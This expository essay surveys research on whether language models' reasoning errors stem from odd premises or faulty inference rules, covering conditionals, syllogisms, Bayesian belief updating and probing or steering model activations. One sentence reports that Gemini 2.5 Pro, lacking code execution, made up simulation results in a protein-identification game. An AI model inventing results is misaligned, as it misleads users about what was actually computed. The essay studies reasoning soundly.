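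Reversing the order of the premises gives better evidence of what the models were doing. It corrected between 20% and 88% of the fallacies, depending on the model, including half of those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some answers might have changed on a second attempt anyway, but the improvement was statistically significant for most of the models. The theory can explain it, because when the premise about Sally's king comes first, there are no alternatives yet to discard. The improvement is harder to explain by a rule of inference, which should apply to premises in any order, or by Henle's idea that the reasoner has altered a premise. The models seem to have dropped possibilities too early, which is closer to a slip than to following a different rule or starting from a different premise.

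Newer models that reason before answering may have the opposite tendency. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested models on inferences where textbook logic and everyday judgment disagree. In textbook logic, an "if" sentence with a false first half is automatically true, so "2 + 2 is not 5" implies "if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside." Most people would call that inference absurd, but the reasoning models accepted nearly every inference of this kind. Versions of the same models without reasoning training often came closer to everyday judgment.

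They then told the models which standard to use. When asked for strict formal logic, nearly all followed the textbook. When asked for what people would naturally infer, they shifted only partway toward the everyday answers. Two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, still chose the textbook answer about as often as the everyday one. The everyday answers came from the literature in logic and linguistics, not from a survey, so we don't know how many people would agree with each one. Still, the habit of following textbook logic was harder to change than Claude Sonnet 5's policy on negation, and some conclusions seem strange only because the model follows the textbook more closely than people do.

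### Back to the alarm and the valve

The model that inferred from the open valve that the alarm was sounding had been told only that if the alarm is sounding, the valve is open. Most people read "only if" into the promise to pay Paul €50 for mowing the lawn, so an engineer who calls the model's inference a fallacy may make the same kind of inference in conversation. The inference is easier to justify for the promise, because the person promising presumably doesn't intend to pay for an unmowed lawn. The model had no similar reason to assume that the valve is open only when the alarm is sounding.

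The first explanation to try depends on the model. In the tests by Morosi and colleagues, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the truth table for "if". If one of these inferred that the alarm was sounding, it would be departing from its usual reading, so a hidden premise about the valve would be a good first guess. Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi K2 and GPT-4o mini read "if" as "if and only if" throughout, so we would expect them to make this inference. Llama had the highest score of all 25 models, but only because the scoring rewarded answers that match people's usual inferences. It matched them on 97% of the cases like the lawn and 17% of those like the pizza in the oven, where a match required dropping the "only if".

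No neutral standard settles what "if" means. Holliday and colleagues report that nearly all philosophers and linguists reject the truth table as an account of the ordinary word, and the models they tested largely rejected inferences that depend on it. *In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026) argues instead that "if A, then B" typically amounts to "B whenever A", which the truth table captures. Even people who prepare logic tests have to choose a reading. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), which corrects two collections of sentences paired with logical formulas, flags "X if P" as ambiguous because it can also serve as a definition. When the context doesn't help, it takes the phrase to mean only that P implies X.

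### Telling an unusual rule from an unusual reading

An unusual reading of "if" should disappear when we remove the word. We can replace the "if" sentence with "The alarm never sounds while the valve is closed", which means the same as the one-way reading. We can also ask the model directly what the original sentence rules out. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of answers across these two tests and the earlier question about the bakery whose lights are on.

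| Test | "If" means "if and only if" | Hidden premise about this valve | Rule of affirming the consequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lights are on whenever the bakery is open, and they are on now. "If" introduces the first claim. Is the bakery open? | Yes | Can't tell | Yes |
| The alarm never sounds while the valve is closed, and the valve is open. Is the alarm sounding? | Can't tell | Yes | Yes |
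| Suppose the valve is open and the alarm silent. Would the original "if" sentence be false? | Yes | No | Probably no |

The "probably" is there because a reasoner with the bad rule might apply it to the imagined situation, notice a contradiction and reject the "if" sentence. A "yes" in the last row favours an unusual reading without proving it. A "no" is stronger evidence against that reading, since a model that took "if" to mean "if and only if" would have to say that the sentence was false.

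A further test can show whether a model always reads "if" as "if and only if" or has people's looser habit of reading it that way. In the suppression task, which the psychologist Ruth Byrne introduced in 1989 and *Belief Revision* (2024) adapted for language models, a second "if" sentence changes how people take the first, either by adding a requirement or by offering another route to the same result. "If a technician turns the wheel, the valve is open" offers another route, so someone who had assumed that only the alarm could open the valve should give up that assumption. A model that always reads "if" as "if and only if" would instead conclude from an open valve both that the alarm is sounding and that a technician is turning the wheel. The bad rule leads to the same double conclusion, so this test can't replace the ones in the table.

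The same three explanations arise for other words, such as "all". In traditional logic, which goes back to Aristotle, "All unicorns are hairy animals" implies that some unicorns are hairy animals. In modern logic it doesn't, because there may be no unicorns. A reasoner who draws the inference may believe that unicorns exist, may take "all unicorns" to imply that they exist, or may follow a rule that leads from "all" to "some". We can distinguish these explanations by telling the reasoner that there are no unicorns. A reasoner who relied on the belief will drop the conclusion and keep the premise. One who takes "all unicorns" to imply that unicorns exist will reject the premise too, because on that reading it is false. One who follows the rule will still infer that some unicorns are hairy animals, while agreeing that there are no unicorns.

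Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Syllogistic Probe*, gave models examples of the 24 forms of syllogism that traditional logic accepts, of which modern logic accepts 15. GPT-5 accepted every example of those 15 and rejected every example of the other nine, in both English and Chinese. Many smaller models mostly agreed with traditional logic. Training a model to reason could change which logic it followed. On English examples about things that exist, Qwen3-8B agreed with modern logic 70% of the time, while the version that thinks before answering did so 98% of the time.

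Gemini 3 Pro was the odd case. The prompt first asked the model whether the things in the argument existed. On English examples about things that exist, Gemini's verdicts matched modern logic 99% of the time. On examples about things that don't exist, such as unicorns, its verdicts matched modern logic only 64% of the time and traditional logic 98% of the time. Testing only one kind of example would have missed this difference. A hidden belief that the things exist would produce the opposite pattern, since it should lead the model to infer "some" from "all" about real animals but not about unicorns. Perhaps the opening question led Gemini to treat the unicorns as real for the sake of the argument. A tester could check this by adding to the prompt that unicorns don't exist.

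## Testing how beliefs change under new evidence

We can judge a deduction valid or invalid, but most evidence only makes a conclusion more or less likely. When a model answers with a probability, its prior serves as the premise and its update rule as the rule of inference. We can't tell from a single answer which of the two is unusual.

### What one probability leaves open

Take again the reasoner who saw the open valve and gave an 83% probability that the alarm was sounding. In that example, an open valve is five times as likely with the alarm as without it. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

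odds after the evidence = odds before × 5.

If the evidence multiplies the odds by 5, a Bayesian reasoner who answers 83%, or odds of about 5, must have started at odds of about 1, a prior of 50%. We can work backwards like this from any answer short of certainty. An answer of 2% would need a prior of about 0.4%, and an answer of 99% a prior of about 95%. Without knowing the prior, we can't say that any of these answers breaks Bayes' rule.

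Other update rules can also produce a final belief of 83%. A reasoner who counts every piece of evidence twice multiplies the odds by 25 instead of 5, and so reaches 83% from a prior of about 17%. A reasoner who ignores its prior reaches 83% from any starting point.

A second piece of evidence separates these three. Suppose a light on the panel is also five times as likely to be on with the alarm as without it, independently of the valve. After seeing the light on, the Bayesian goes from 83% to 96%, the reasoner who double-counts goes to 99%, and the one who ignores earlier beliefs stays at 83%. Different priors can no longer explain the differences, because all three started the second update from 83%. But a reasoner who ignores only its original prior, and weighs the valve and the light together, would also reach 96%, so a tester has to change the prior to distinguish it from the Bayesian.

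### Why watching an agent does not reveal its goals

People who try to infer what an agent wants from what it does have a similar problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward function, which scores possible actions, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever reward function it is given. They assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so watching it for longer wouldn't help.

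Someone who always takes the stairs may want exercise and plan sensibly. But they may instead hate exercise and reliably do the opposite of what they want, or want nothing and climb stairs out of fixed habit. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle which is right. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and show that absurd explanations like the fixed habit are among the simplest. Reversing both the person's goals and the way they plan also adds almost nothing to the length. They argue, without a proof, that the explanation people would find sensible is longer, because it has to specify exactly how biased people are and when. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone can't supply.

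Testing a reasoner's rules of inference requires assumptions about its premises, even when we can observe a long series of belief updates. Suppose a reasoner thinks tails is more likely after every head. This may be the gambler's fallacy, or it may be correct updating from a prior on which tosses tend to alternate. Any set of predictions about the next toss, one for each possible history, fits Bayes' rule under some prior. We can construct that prior by multiplying the predictions along each sequence of tosses to get the sequence's probability. A tester therefore has to fix at least one premise, such as that the tosses are independent with a constant chance of heads, and check that the model accepts it.

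### One head in two tosses, or twenty in forty

With that premise fixed, suppose a reasoner starts with a uniform prior, on which every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *k* heads in *n* tosses, Bayes' rule gives a probability of heads on the next toss of

*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

One reasoner has seen one head in two tosses, which gives 2/4, and another has seen twenty heads in forty, which gives 21/42, so both put the probability of heads at 0.5. If each then sees one more head, the first prediction rises to 3/5, or 0.6, and the second to 22/43, or about 0.51. The second reasoner had much more evidence for the same answer, but that showed only when new evidence arrived.

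Another check, which works for any prior, is whether the current prediction equals the average of the possible next predictions, weighted by their probability. After one head in two tosses of the coin, the next toss will move the prediction from 0.5 to either 0.6 or 0.4 with equal probability, which averages to 0.5. A reasoner who would move to 0.7 after a head and stay at 0.5 after a tail expects an average of 0.6, so they should already predict 0.6. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) calls this requirement, the martingale property, a necessary condition of Bayesian learning when the order of the data doesn't matter, and reports earlier experiments in which language models violated it.

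*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied related checks to reasoning models' beliefs as experimental data came in. The beliefs changed most at the first step, and later updates were better calibrated, which suggests that the first data replaced most of the prior. If so, these models briefly resembled the reasoner who ignores earlier beliefs.

### How many tosses an answer is worth

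In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a larger experiment on the coin example. They distinguish a belief's content (what it predicts now) from its weight (how many new observations it counts for). For the ideal reasoner, a belief based on one head in two tosses has a weight of 2, and a belief based on twenty heads in forty tosses has a weight of 40.

Nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, received prompts about a coin with an unknown but fixed chance of heads and independent tosses. Some prompts listed up to 64 tosses in order (a record), while others gave only the counts, such as 48 heads and 16 tails (a summary). Both kinds of prompt then added the same new tosses, usually 16, of which 4 or 12 were heads. Without reasoning first, the model had to say how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, or how probable heads was on the next toss.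 The correct answers to these two questions differ only in scale.

To measure weight, Li and colleagues fitted the equation

*p* = *c* + *a*π + *S*κ,

where *p* is the answer after the new tosses, π is the share of heads in the old tosses and κ the share in the new ones. The slope *a* measures how strongly the old evidence still affects the answer, and *S* how strongly the new evidence does. If there are *m* new tosses, the weight is

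*w* = *m* × *a* / *S*.

We can check this on the ideal reasoner with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones. With 48 heads in the old tosses and 4 in the new, the prediction is 53/82, or about 0.646. With only 16 heads in the old tosses, it is 21/82, or about 0.256. Lowering π by 0.5 therefore lowers the prediction by 0.390, so *a* is about 0.78. Keeping the 48 old heads but raising the new ones from 4 to 12 gives a prediction of 61/82, or about 0.744. Raising κ by 0.5 therefore adds 0.098, so *S* is about 0.195. The weight is 16 × 0.78 / 0.195 = 64, which is the number of old tosses. A model that moved all its answers proportionally closer to 50% would shrink both slopes by the same factor, leaving the weight unchanged.

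The table shows what 64 tosses were worth to each model. An ideal reasoner would have 64 in every cell.

| Model | Next 100 tosses: record | Next 100 tosses: summary | Next toss: record | Next toss: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Gemma-3-27B | unreadable | unreadable | 24 | 13 |
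| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The models weighted the same 64 tosses as if there were 20 to 53 of them when given a record, and 9 to 151 when given a summary. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. Differences this large can change predictions considerably. Suppose 75% of the old tosses were heads, but only 4 of the 16 new ones are. The right prediction for the probability of heads is about 0.65, but giving the old tosses a weight of 9 would lead to a prediction of 0.44, and a weight of 151 would lead to 0.70.

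No prior about the coin can explain why a model would give the full record of tosses and its summary different weight. If the chance of heads is θ, the probability of a particular record with *k* heads in *n* tosses is θ^*k* (1 − θ)^(*n* − *k*). The probability of the matching summary is that expression multiplied by the number of possible orders of heads and tails. That number doesn't depend on θ, so it cancels in Bayes' rule whatever the prior is. A model that accepts the stated premises and still weighs the two forms differently seems to be updating by a different rule.

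The weights don't describe one coherent alternative rule, though. For the question about 100 tosses, Qwen3-235B's summary weight of 100 is an average over different kinds of answer. In 74% of cases, the model repeated the summary's proportion and ignored the new tosses. In other cases, it correctly added the two sets of counts or followed only the new ones.

Most of the problem disappeared when Li and colleagues let three of the models (Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-122B) reason before answering. The models nearly always wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated from the total, and 64 tosses were then worth 58 to 67 in either form. The remaining errors were mostly miscounts. In one example, Qwen3-32B started from a false premise because it counted 26 heads in a record that had 27, but it updated correctly from that count and got 41% instead of 42%.

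Three proprietary models did better than most of the open ones. Gemini 4 Argon, with reasoning switched off, gave both a record and a summary a weight of 58 to 64. Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning can't be switched off, gave both 66. GPT-6 Sol, without reasoning, gave a record 67 to 72 but a summary only 39 to 49. The final replies alone don't show how any of these models arrived at these weights.

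Li and colleagues propose that the open models store no count of the evidence behind a belief and re-estimate its weight from the text each time. They tested this partly by steering, or changing a model's internal activations in a chosen direction. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, steering could shift a prediction about as far as a different record of tosses would have. Sixteen new tosses then removed most of the shift, while a passage about a town library left it in place. The steered prediction could therefore match one based on evidence, but it had little of the same resistance to new evidence.

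### Whether the models trust lists and counts differently

A defender of the models could say that the missing premise is about the source rather than the coin. Whoever prepared the summary may have miscounted, or whoever copied the record may have left something out. A reasoner who suspected one of these errors would be right to treat the summary and the record differently, and could still be using an ordinary update rule.

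But the weight a model gives a summary shouldn't depend on the question that follows. Qwen3-8B gave the summary more weight than the record when asked about the next 100 tosses (56 against 40), but less when asked about the next toss (13 against 32). Models also differ in which form they favour. On the next toss, Gemma-3-27B gave the summary about half as much weight as the record, while Qwen3.8-27B gave it almost four times as much.

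The explanation fits Qwen3.8-27B best. This model may treat counts as more reliable than lists. If so, it would discount the new tosses, which were also written out as a list, and the summary's weight would rise above 64. When Li and colleagues gave the new tosses as counts instead, the model's estimate did move much further. But if the model discounted all lists equally, the discounts on the record and the new tosses would cancel, and the record would have a weight of 64. Its actual weight was 38 or 28. After reasoning, the model gave the record a weight of 63 and the summary 67, though nothing in the prompt had given it a reason to treat lists as more reliable than before.

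In the experiment, the models were also given a probability of heads from a source and told that the source had been accurate 95% or 55% of the time. An ideal reasoner would discount the less reliable source from the start and abandon its figure once the tosses contradicted it. When asked about the next 100 tosses, only Qwen3-32B of the six models tested did both, and Llama-3.1-8B did neither. Models that handle stated reliability this poorly seem unlikely to make fine judgments about unstated reliability.

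Layout also affected how Llama-3.1-8B used new evidence. When sixteen new tosses followed a record of 64 on the same line, the model ignored them completely in predicting the next outcome. When they came on a new line under a short heading, it gave them almost twice the influence they should have under Bayes' rule. A belief about the source is unlikely to explain this difference.

Li and colleagues did not vary the reliability of the records and summaries, which would be the most direct test. A tester could say that a program had produced the counts from the full list and that someone had checked both. If the weights still differed, trust would no longer explain the difference. On present evidence, the quick answers seem to vary with the layout and question rather than follow a single rule, and the models that reasoned first could apply the ordinary rule.

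### Holding a model to its own probabilities

Li and colleagues could calculate the right weight because they supplied all the evidence. For most questions, the model has its own prior, which a tester has to ask for. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for studying sycophancy, prompts a model for its prior, for how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false, and for its probability after the evidence. It then compares the last figure with the one Bayes' rule gives from the other three. A model that answered 10%, 100% and 20% about the alarm and the valve should give 36% as its final probability. An answer of 83% would be inconsistent with its own premises. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measured this kind of consistency in models trained only to predict text, and found that larger and more capable models were more consistent.

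The method works only if the model's probabilities belong to one set of beliefs. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, checked this by asking models for the probabilities of related future events, which must follow certain rules. For example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% with critics than at least 90%. When they asked about each event in a separate chat, the answers broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and rule. When they asked in a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30. A tester who takes the prior from one chat and the updated probability from another could therefore mistake a change of premise for a faulty update.

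Filbry and colleagues then tested how models update their beliefs. In a game where the model had to identify an invented protein, the prompt gave it a prior over eight classes and the exact probability of each experimental result. Models that answered immediately strayed far from Bayes' rule after only a few experiments. When they reasoned first, they followed it very closely, and their remaining errors were numerical. In a harder version, which has no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified simulation as the method, but it had no way to run one and made up the results. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal reasoner.

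A wrong answer can also come from a later step, when the model turns its beliefs into a choice. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines that step in a flight recommendation task. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a user, then sees which one the user prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the model must infer how much the user cares about each. An ideal Bayesian assistant starts with a prior over possible preferences and updates it after every round.

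Tsvilodub and colleagues compared two versions of Gemma 2 9B. One had learned from a Bayesian assistant's flight recommendations, including its early mistakes, and the other from the user's true choices. The first agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%, while the original model did little better than guessing. To explain the difference, they used probes on the models' activations to estimate what each version believed about the user, then put those beliefs into the exact formula for choosing a flight. Agreement rose only from 84% to 86% for the first version, but from 69% to 78% for the second.

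So the first version chose about as well as its beliefs allowed, and most of its remaining errors came from those beliefs. The second version had worse beliefs and also used them less well. Inserting one version's beliefs into the other supported this. On a test of whether recommendations changed when they should, where guessing scores about 50%, the second version scored 52% with its own beliefs inserted and 61% with the first version's. The first version scored 77% with its own.

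Tsvilodub and colleagues trained the probes to predict the ideal assistant's beliefs, which is a weakness because a probe may pick up information that the model has but doesn't use as a belief about the user. The calculation also starts from beliefs the model has already formed, so we learn more from it about how the model gets from belief to choice than from evidence to belief.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

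All of these tests assume that the model has something stable that can be called a belief. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision maker can act on the beliefs it reports even if they don't obey the laws of probability, so separate tests are needed for whether a model's reported probabilities are consistent with each other and whether its actions are consistent with what it says. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested on a large scale whether models act consistently with what they say.

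They used 500 cases in each of three areas: deciding whether to test patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case they asked a model 16 questions. In three, the model rated how likely something was, as a number or on a scale. In the other 13 it made decisions, many of them equivalent. For instance, a model might be told to recommend a test if the probability of disease was above 33%, asked whether to test when missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that gains two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise. Someone who only maximizes the expected score should recommend the test or take the bet above the same probability, one in three.

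Smolin and Wilder then inferred a single number, the degree of belief, from some of a model's answers in a case and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. For the best models, the stated probability alone was over 90% as informative as all the other answers together. Weaker models were less predictable and often required a higher probability before acting when the decision was framed as a bet. That could be a framing error or ordinary risk aversion, the same kind of ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

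Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a single number can encode any behaviour if the mapping from the number to the answers is complicated enough. They therefore allowed only simple mappings, in which a higher degree of belief always makes the matching action more likely. Given that assumption about how beliefs guide action, their success is evidence that capable models act on something like a belief. It doesn't show that the belief responds correctly to evidence, since a model could act consistently on a belief it formed badly.

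The belief also varied between runs of the same model. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability after each chain of thought. About half of the variation in the answers came from which chain the model had written. A tester who wants to measure an update should therefore save one chain of thought and ask for the probability before and after adding the new evidence to it. Otherwise, the tester may mistake a difference between two chains for a response to the evidence.

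## Looking inside the model for premises and for validity

The tests so far change a model's input and compare its outputs. If the model's weights are public, a tester can also record and alter its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

Ideally, a tester could find a stored claim and a general inference procedure in the model, and change each without affecting the other. Suppose the claim is that the valve opens only when the alarm sounds. Removing that claim should stop the model from inferring from an open valve that the alarm sounded, but should not change how it reasons about bakeries. Disabling the procedure should affect the model's conclusions about both valves and bakeries, but the model should still be able to repeat the facts about them. The tester could then see which change removed the strange conclusion.

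Very small networks show something close to this separation between premises and rules of inference, though language models separate them much less cleanly. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) describes networks that infer a hidden cause from its effects. They combine two pieces of evidence in the same way whatever the evidence is about, and a belief about the cause then appears along one direction in the activations. The procedure is cruder than Bayes' rule because the belief reflects which way the evidence points but not how much of it there is.

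### Probes and steering

To build a probe for truth, researchers run many true and false statements through the model and save the activations at one layer, usually at the last word. They train a classifier to tell true statements from false ones using only these activations, then test it on new statements. The classifier has to be simple, often just a weighted sum compared with a threshold, because a powerful one might compute the answer itself. As *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) explains, success with a simple probe is evidence that the activations hold the information in an easily accessible form.

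A probe may not detect the information the researchers had in mind. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) discusses probes trained on statements without negations. They were over 80% accurate on common facts like "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on negated sentences. The probes had learned something that matches truth only in sentences without "not".

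A model may also hold information that it doesn't use. *COMPASS* (2026) looked at attention heads, the components that move information from earlier words to later ones. Many heads carried a readable signal of whether the model's answer was correct, but only in a few heads did changing that signal affect the answer. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) points out that something in the activations can also affect behaviour even if none of the probes tried can read it. So a failed probe is weak evidence that the model lacks a premise.

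Steering tests whether a model uses the information about truth in its activations by changing them and observing the effect. A common method subtracts the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones, and the difference gives a direction. If a model had only two activations, averaging (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones, the difference would be (2, 0). Adding this to the activations for a false statement, say (1.2, 0.5), gives (3.2, 0.5), which is close to the average for true statements. If the model then treats the statement as true, the direction affects its behavior.

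Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a network trained on the board game Othello. A probe could read the colour of the tile on each square from the network's activations. When researchers changed the activations for one square from black to white, the network chose moves that suited a white tile there. But steering can imitate a belief without reproducing its resistance to evidence. In the coin experiments, sixteen new tosses removed most of the effect.

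### Believable conclusions

"All students read. Some readers are professors. So some students are professors." The argument is invalid, because the readers who are professors might not be students, but the conclusion is easy to believe. Psychologists have known since at least the early 1980s that people often accept arguments like this. A content effect is a change in people's judgments of validity caused by how believable the claims are.

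Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues showed in a 2024 paper that language models have content effects too. They tested the models on syllogisms and the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reported that models judged syllogisms much more accurately when the conclusions were plausible. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found the same effect in most of 14 later models.

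A content effect is hard to classify as a difference in premises or in rules. The model might have a bad rule, such as accepting any believable conclusion. It might add true background premises that make some of the arguments valid. Or, as Henle suggested about people, it might be doing a different task, judging whether the conclusion is true instead of whether it follows.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the cause inside ten open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They built 1,280 syllogisms from sets of three related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. One valid syllogism with a false conclusion was "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats." (They assumed that canines exist, as is standard in traditional logic.) The table shows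 how often Qwen2.5-32B judged the arguments correctly when it had to answer immediately.

| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 60.9% |
| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98.0% |

They measured the content effect as the average of the two gaps. Here the gaps are 39.1 and 30.5 percentage points, so the effect is 34.8 points. Across the ten models, the effect ranged from 6 to 42 points for immediate answers. When the models reasoned step by step, the effect was at most 15 points and close to zero for several models.

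### Directions for validity and plausibility

For each layer of a model, Bertolazzi and colleagues calculated a validity direction by averaging the activations for arguments that the model labeled valid and subtracting the average for those it labeled invalid. They used the model's labels, right or wrong, because they wanted to know what the model treated as valid. They calculated a plausibility direction in the same way from single statements that the model labeled true or false.

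The researchers tested each direction by shifting the model's activations along it, away from the answer the model was about to give. In the later layers, shifting along the validity direction reversed nearly all "valid" and "invalid" verdicts, and shifting along the plausibility direction reversed nearly all "true" and "false" ones. Neither shift had much effect in the early layers.

The directions for validity and plausibility were also similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for directions at right angles, was 0.48 to 0.64 in the two models examined most closely. Validity's similarity to two control directions, one for harmless requests and one for whether one term is broader than another, was between −0.17 and 0.13, so the overlap doesn't come merely from asking the model to choose between two labels.

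Adding or subtracting the plausibility direction changed the models' judgments of validity, and doing the same with the validity direction changed their judgments of truth. In nine of the ten models, these interventions reversed more than three-quarters of the answers at one layer or more. In the tenth, Qwen3-4B, the figure was about half.

Models with more similar directions tended to have larger content effects. In a regression on 57 combinations of model and prompt, an increase of 0.1 in similarity was associated with a content effect about 5.6 points larger, though this estimate is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1 to 10 points). The type of prompt mattered much more. Answering immediately instead of reasoning step by step was associated with a content effect 18.8 points larger.

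Step-by-step reasoning also didn't make the directions significantly less similar, so the overlap can't be enough to cause the bias on its own. A plausible explanation is that the overlap mainly affects arguments near the boundary between "valid" and "invalid". In Qwen2.5-32B, many arguments were near that boundary when the model answered immediately, and a small push from plausibility could change the answer. After step-by-step reasoning, most were well away from it.

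Some of the similarity could also arise because "valid" and "true" have similar meanings and both express approval. Bertolazzi and colleagues took the activations just before the model wrote its verdict, and all their prompts for the validity task asked for the word "valid" or "invalid". In the later layers, the model may be preparing to write "valid" in one task and "true" in the other. The control for harmlessness helps, since "harmless" is a favourable word too, but a better test would have the model answer with arbitrary letters and change which letter means "valid".

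### Whether removing the bias improves the logic

In their last experiment, Bertolazzi and colleagues tried to separate validity from plausibility. They subtracted the model's average activations when it judged truth from its average activations when it judged validity, then added 1.5 times the difference to its activations as it judged new arguments. At the layer they considered best for Qwen2.5-32B, this cut the content effect from 34.8 points to 7.2, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%.

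The gaps became much smaller but accuracy barely changed, so the model must have got worse at some of the arguments where believability used to help it. This partly supports Henle's suggestion about the task. Pushing the model away from the state in which it judges truth made its verdicts depend less on truth, as we would expect if it had been partly judging truth instead of validity. But if it had also been able to tell which arguments were valid, it should have become much more accurate.

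Valentino and colleagues had mixed results with a different kind of steering. They calculated a direction from correct answers and answers biased by content, then applied it at a fixed strength. It reduced the content effect in most of their models but didn't help Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen 2.5 3B when the prompt gave no worked examples. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the best result on such prompts came from pushing away from the correct answers, which is less surprising given that the direction mainly traded accuracy on valid arguments for accuracy on invalid ones.

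They therefore developed a method that chooses which way to push for each argument by comparing the argument's activations with stored examples that researchers have labelled valid or invalid. This raised accuracy by up to 15 points. The method is useful, but it shows less about the model's own reasoning, because an outside classifier has already predicted whether the argument is valid. As with any probe, the model may contain information about validity without normally using it.

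The choice of score also matters for such methods. Valentino and colleagues divide accuracy by the content effect, so their score rises sharply as the effect approaches zero. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it rose from 16 to 94 although accuracy improved by only one point. A 2026 competition on syllogisms, described in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), also combined accuracy and content effect in one score. One entrant warned in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) that, in a small sample, this score could too heavily penalise accurate systems with little bias. Reporting accuracy separately for each of the four kinds of argument is safer.

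### Why the overlap blurs the line between premise and rule

In these models, steering along the direction for "this is true" also changes which arguments the model calls valid, so a tester can't rely on it to change the model's beliefs while leaving its logic alone. If steering makes a model stop accepting the inference from the open valve to the alarm, the changed answer doesn't show whether the model has dropped a claim about the valve or become less likely to call any argument valid.

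Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that the overlap comes from training, because most valid arguments in ordinary text also have true premises. They haven't tested this. If they are right, training a model on many valid arguments with absurd premises should make the two directions less similar.

But the overlap is between two verdicts, and giving a verdict on an argument is different from following a rule of inference. Someone can accept the claim "This argument is valid" and still not draw the conclusion, as Carroll's Tortoise repeatedly does. Conversely, a model could reason well but be bad at labelling arguments as valid or invalid. To find the rule, if there is one, we have to look at how the model gets from the premises to a conclusion.

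### A circuit for syllogisms

In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) looked for a circuit, meaning a small set of components, that completes syllogisms in GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. They gave the model prompts like "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and compared its scores for C, the correct continuation, and B.

Their main method was activation patching. They ran the model on the original prompt and saved its activations, then ran it on an altered prompt. During the second run, they replaced one component's activations with the saved ones. If this moved the model back towards its original answer, the component probably mattered.

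They altered the prompt in two ways. First, to find the components that carry out the inference procedure, they changed only the second B, giving "All A are B. All D are C". This breaks the link between the premises, so restoring the right component should restore the preference for C. Second, to find the components that carry the procedure's content, the particular letters, to the end of the prompt, they changed all the letters but kept the form.

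The circuit first favours the wrong answer, B, because early components copy the first premise. Other components detect that B has appeared twice, and one attention head uses this to suppress B. Later heads carry the remaining information to the end of the prompt, where the model answers C. To check the circuit, Kim and colleagues replaced the output of its heads with their average values, and performance fell. When they instead did this to every head outside the circuit, performance recovered completely. The circuit was therefore both necessary and sufficient for syllogisms made of letters. It also worked with numbers instead of letters, or "each" instead of "all".

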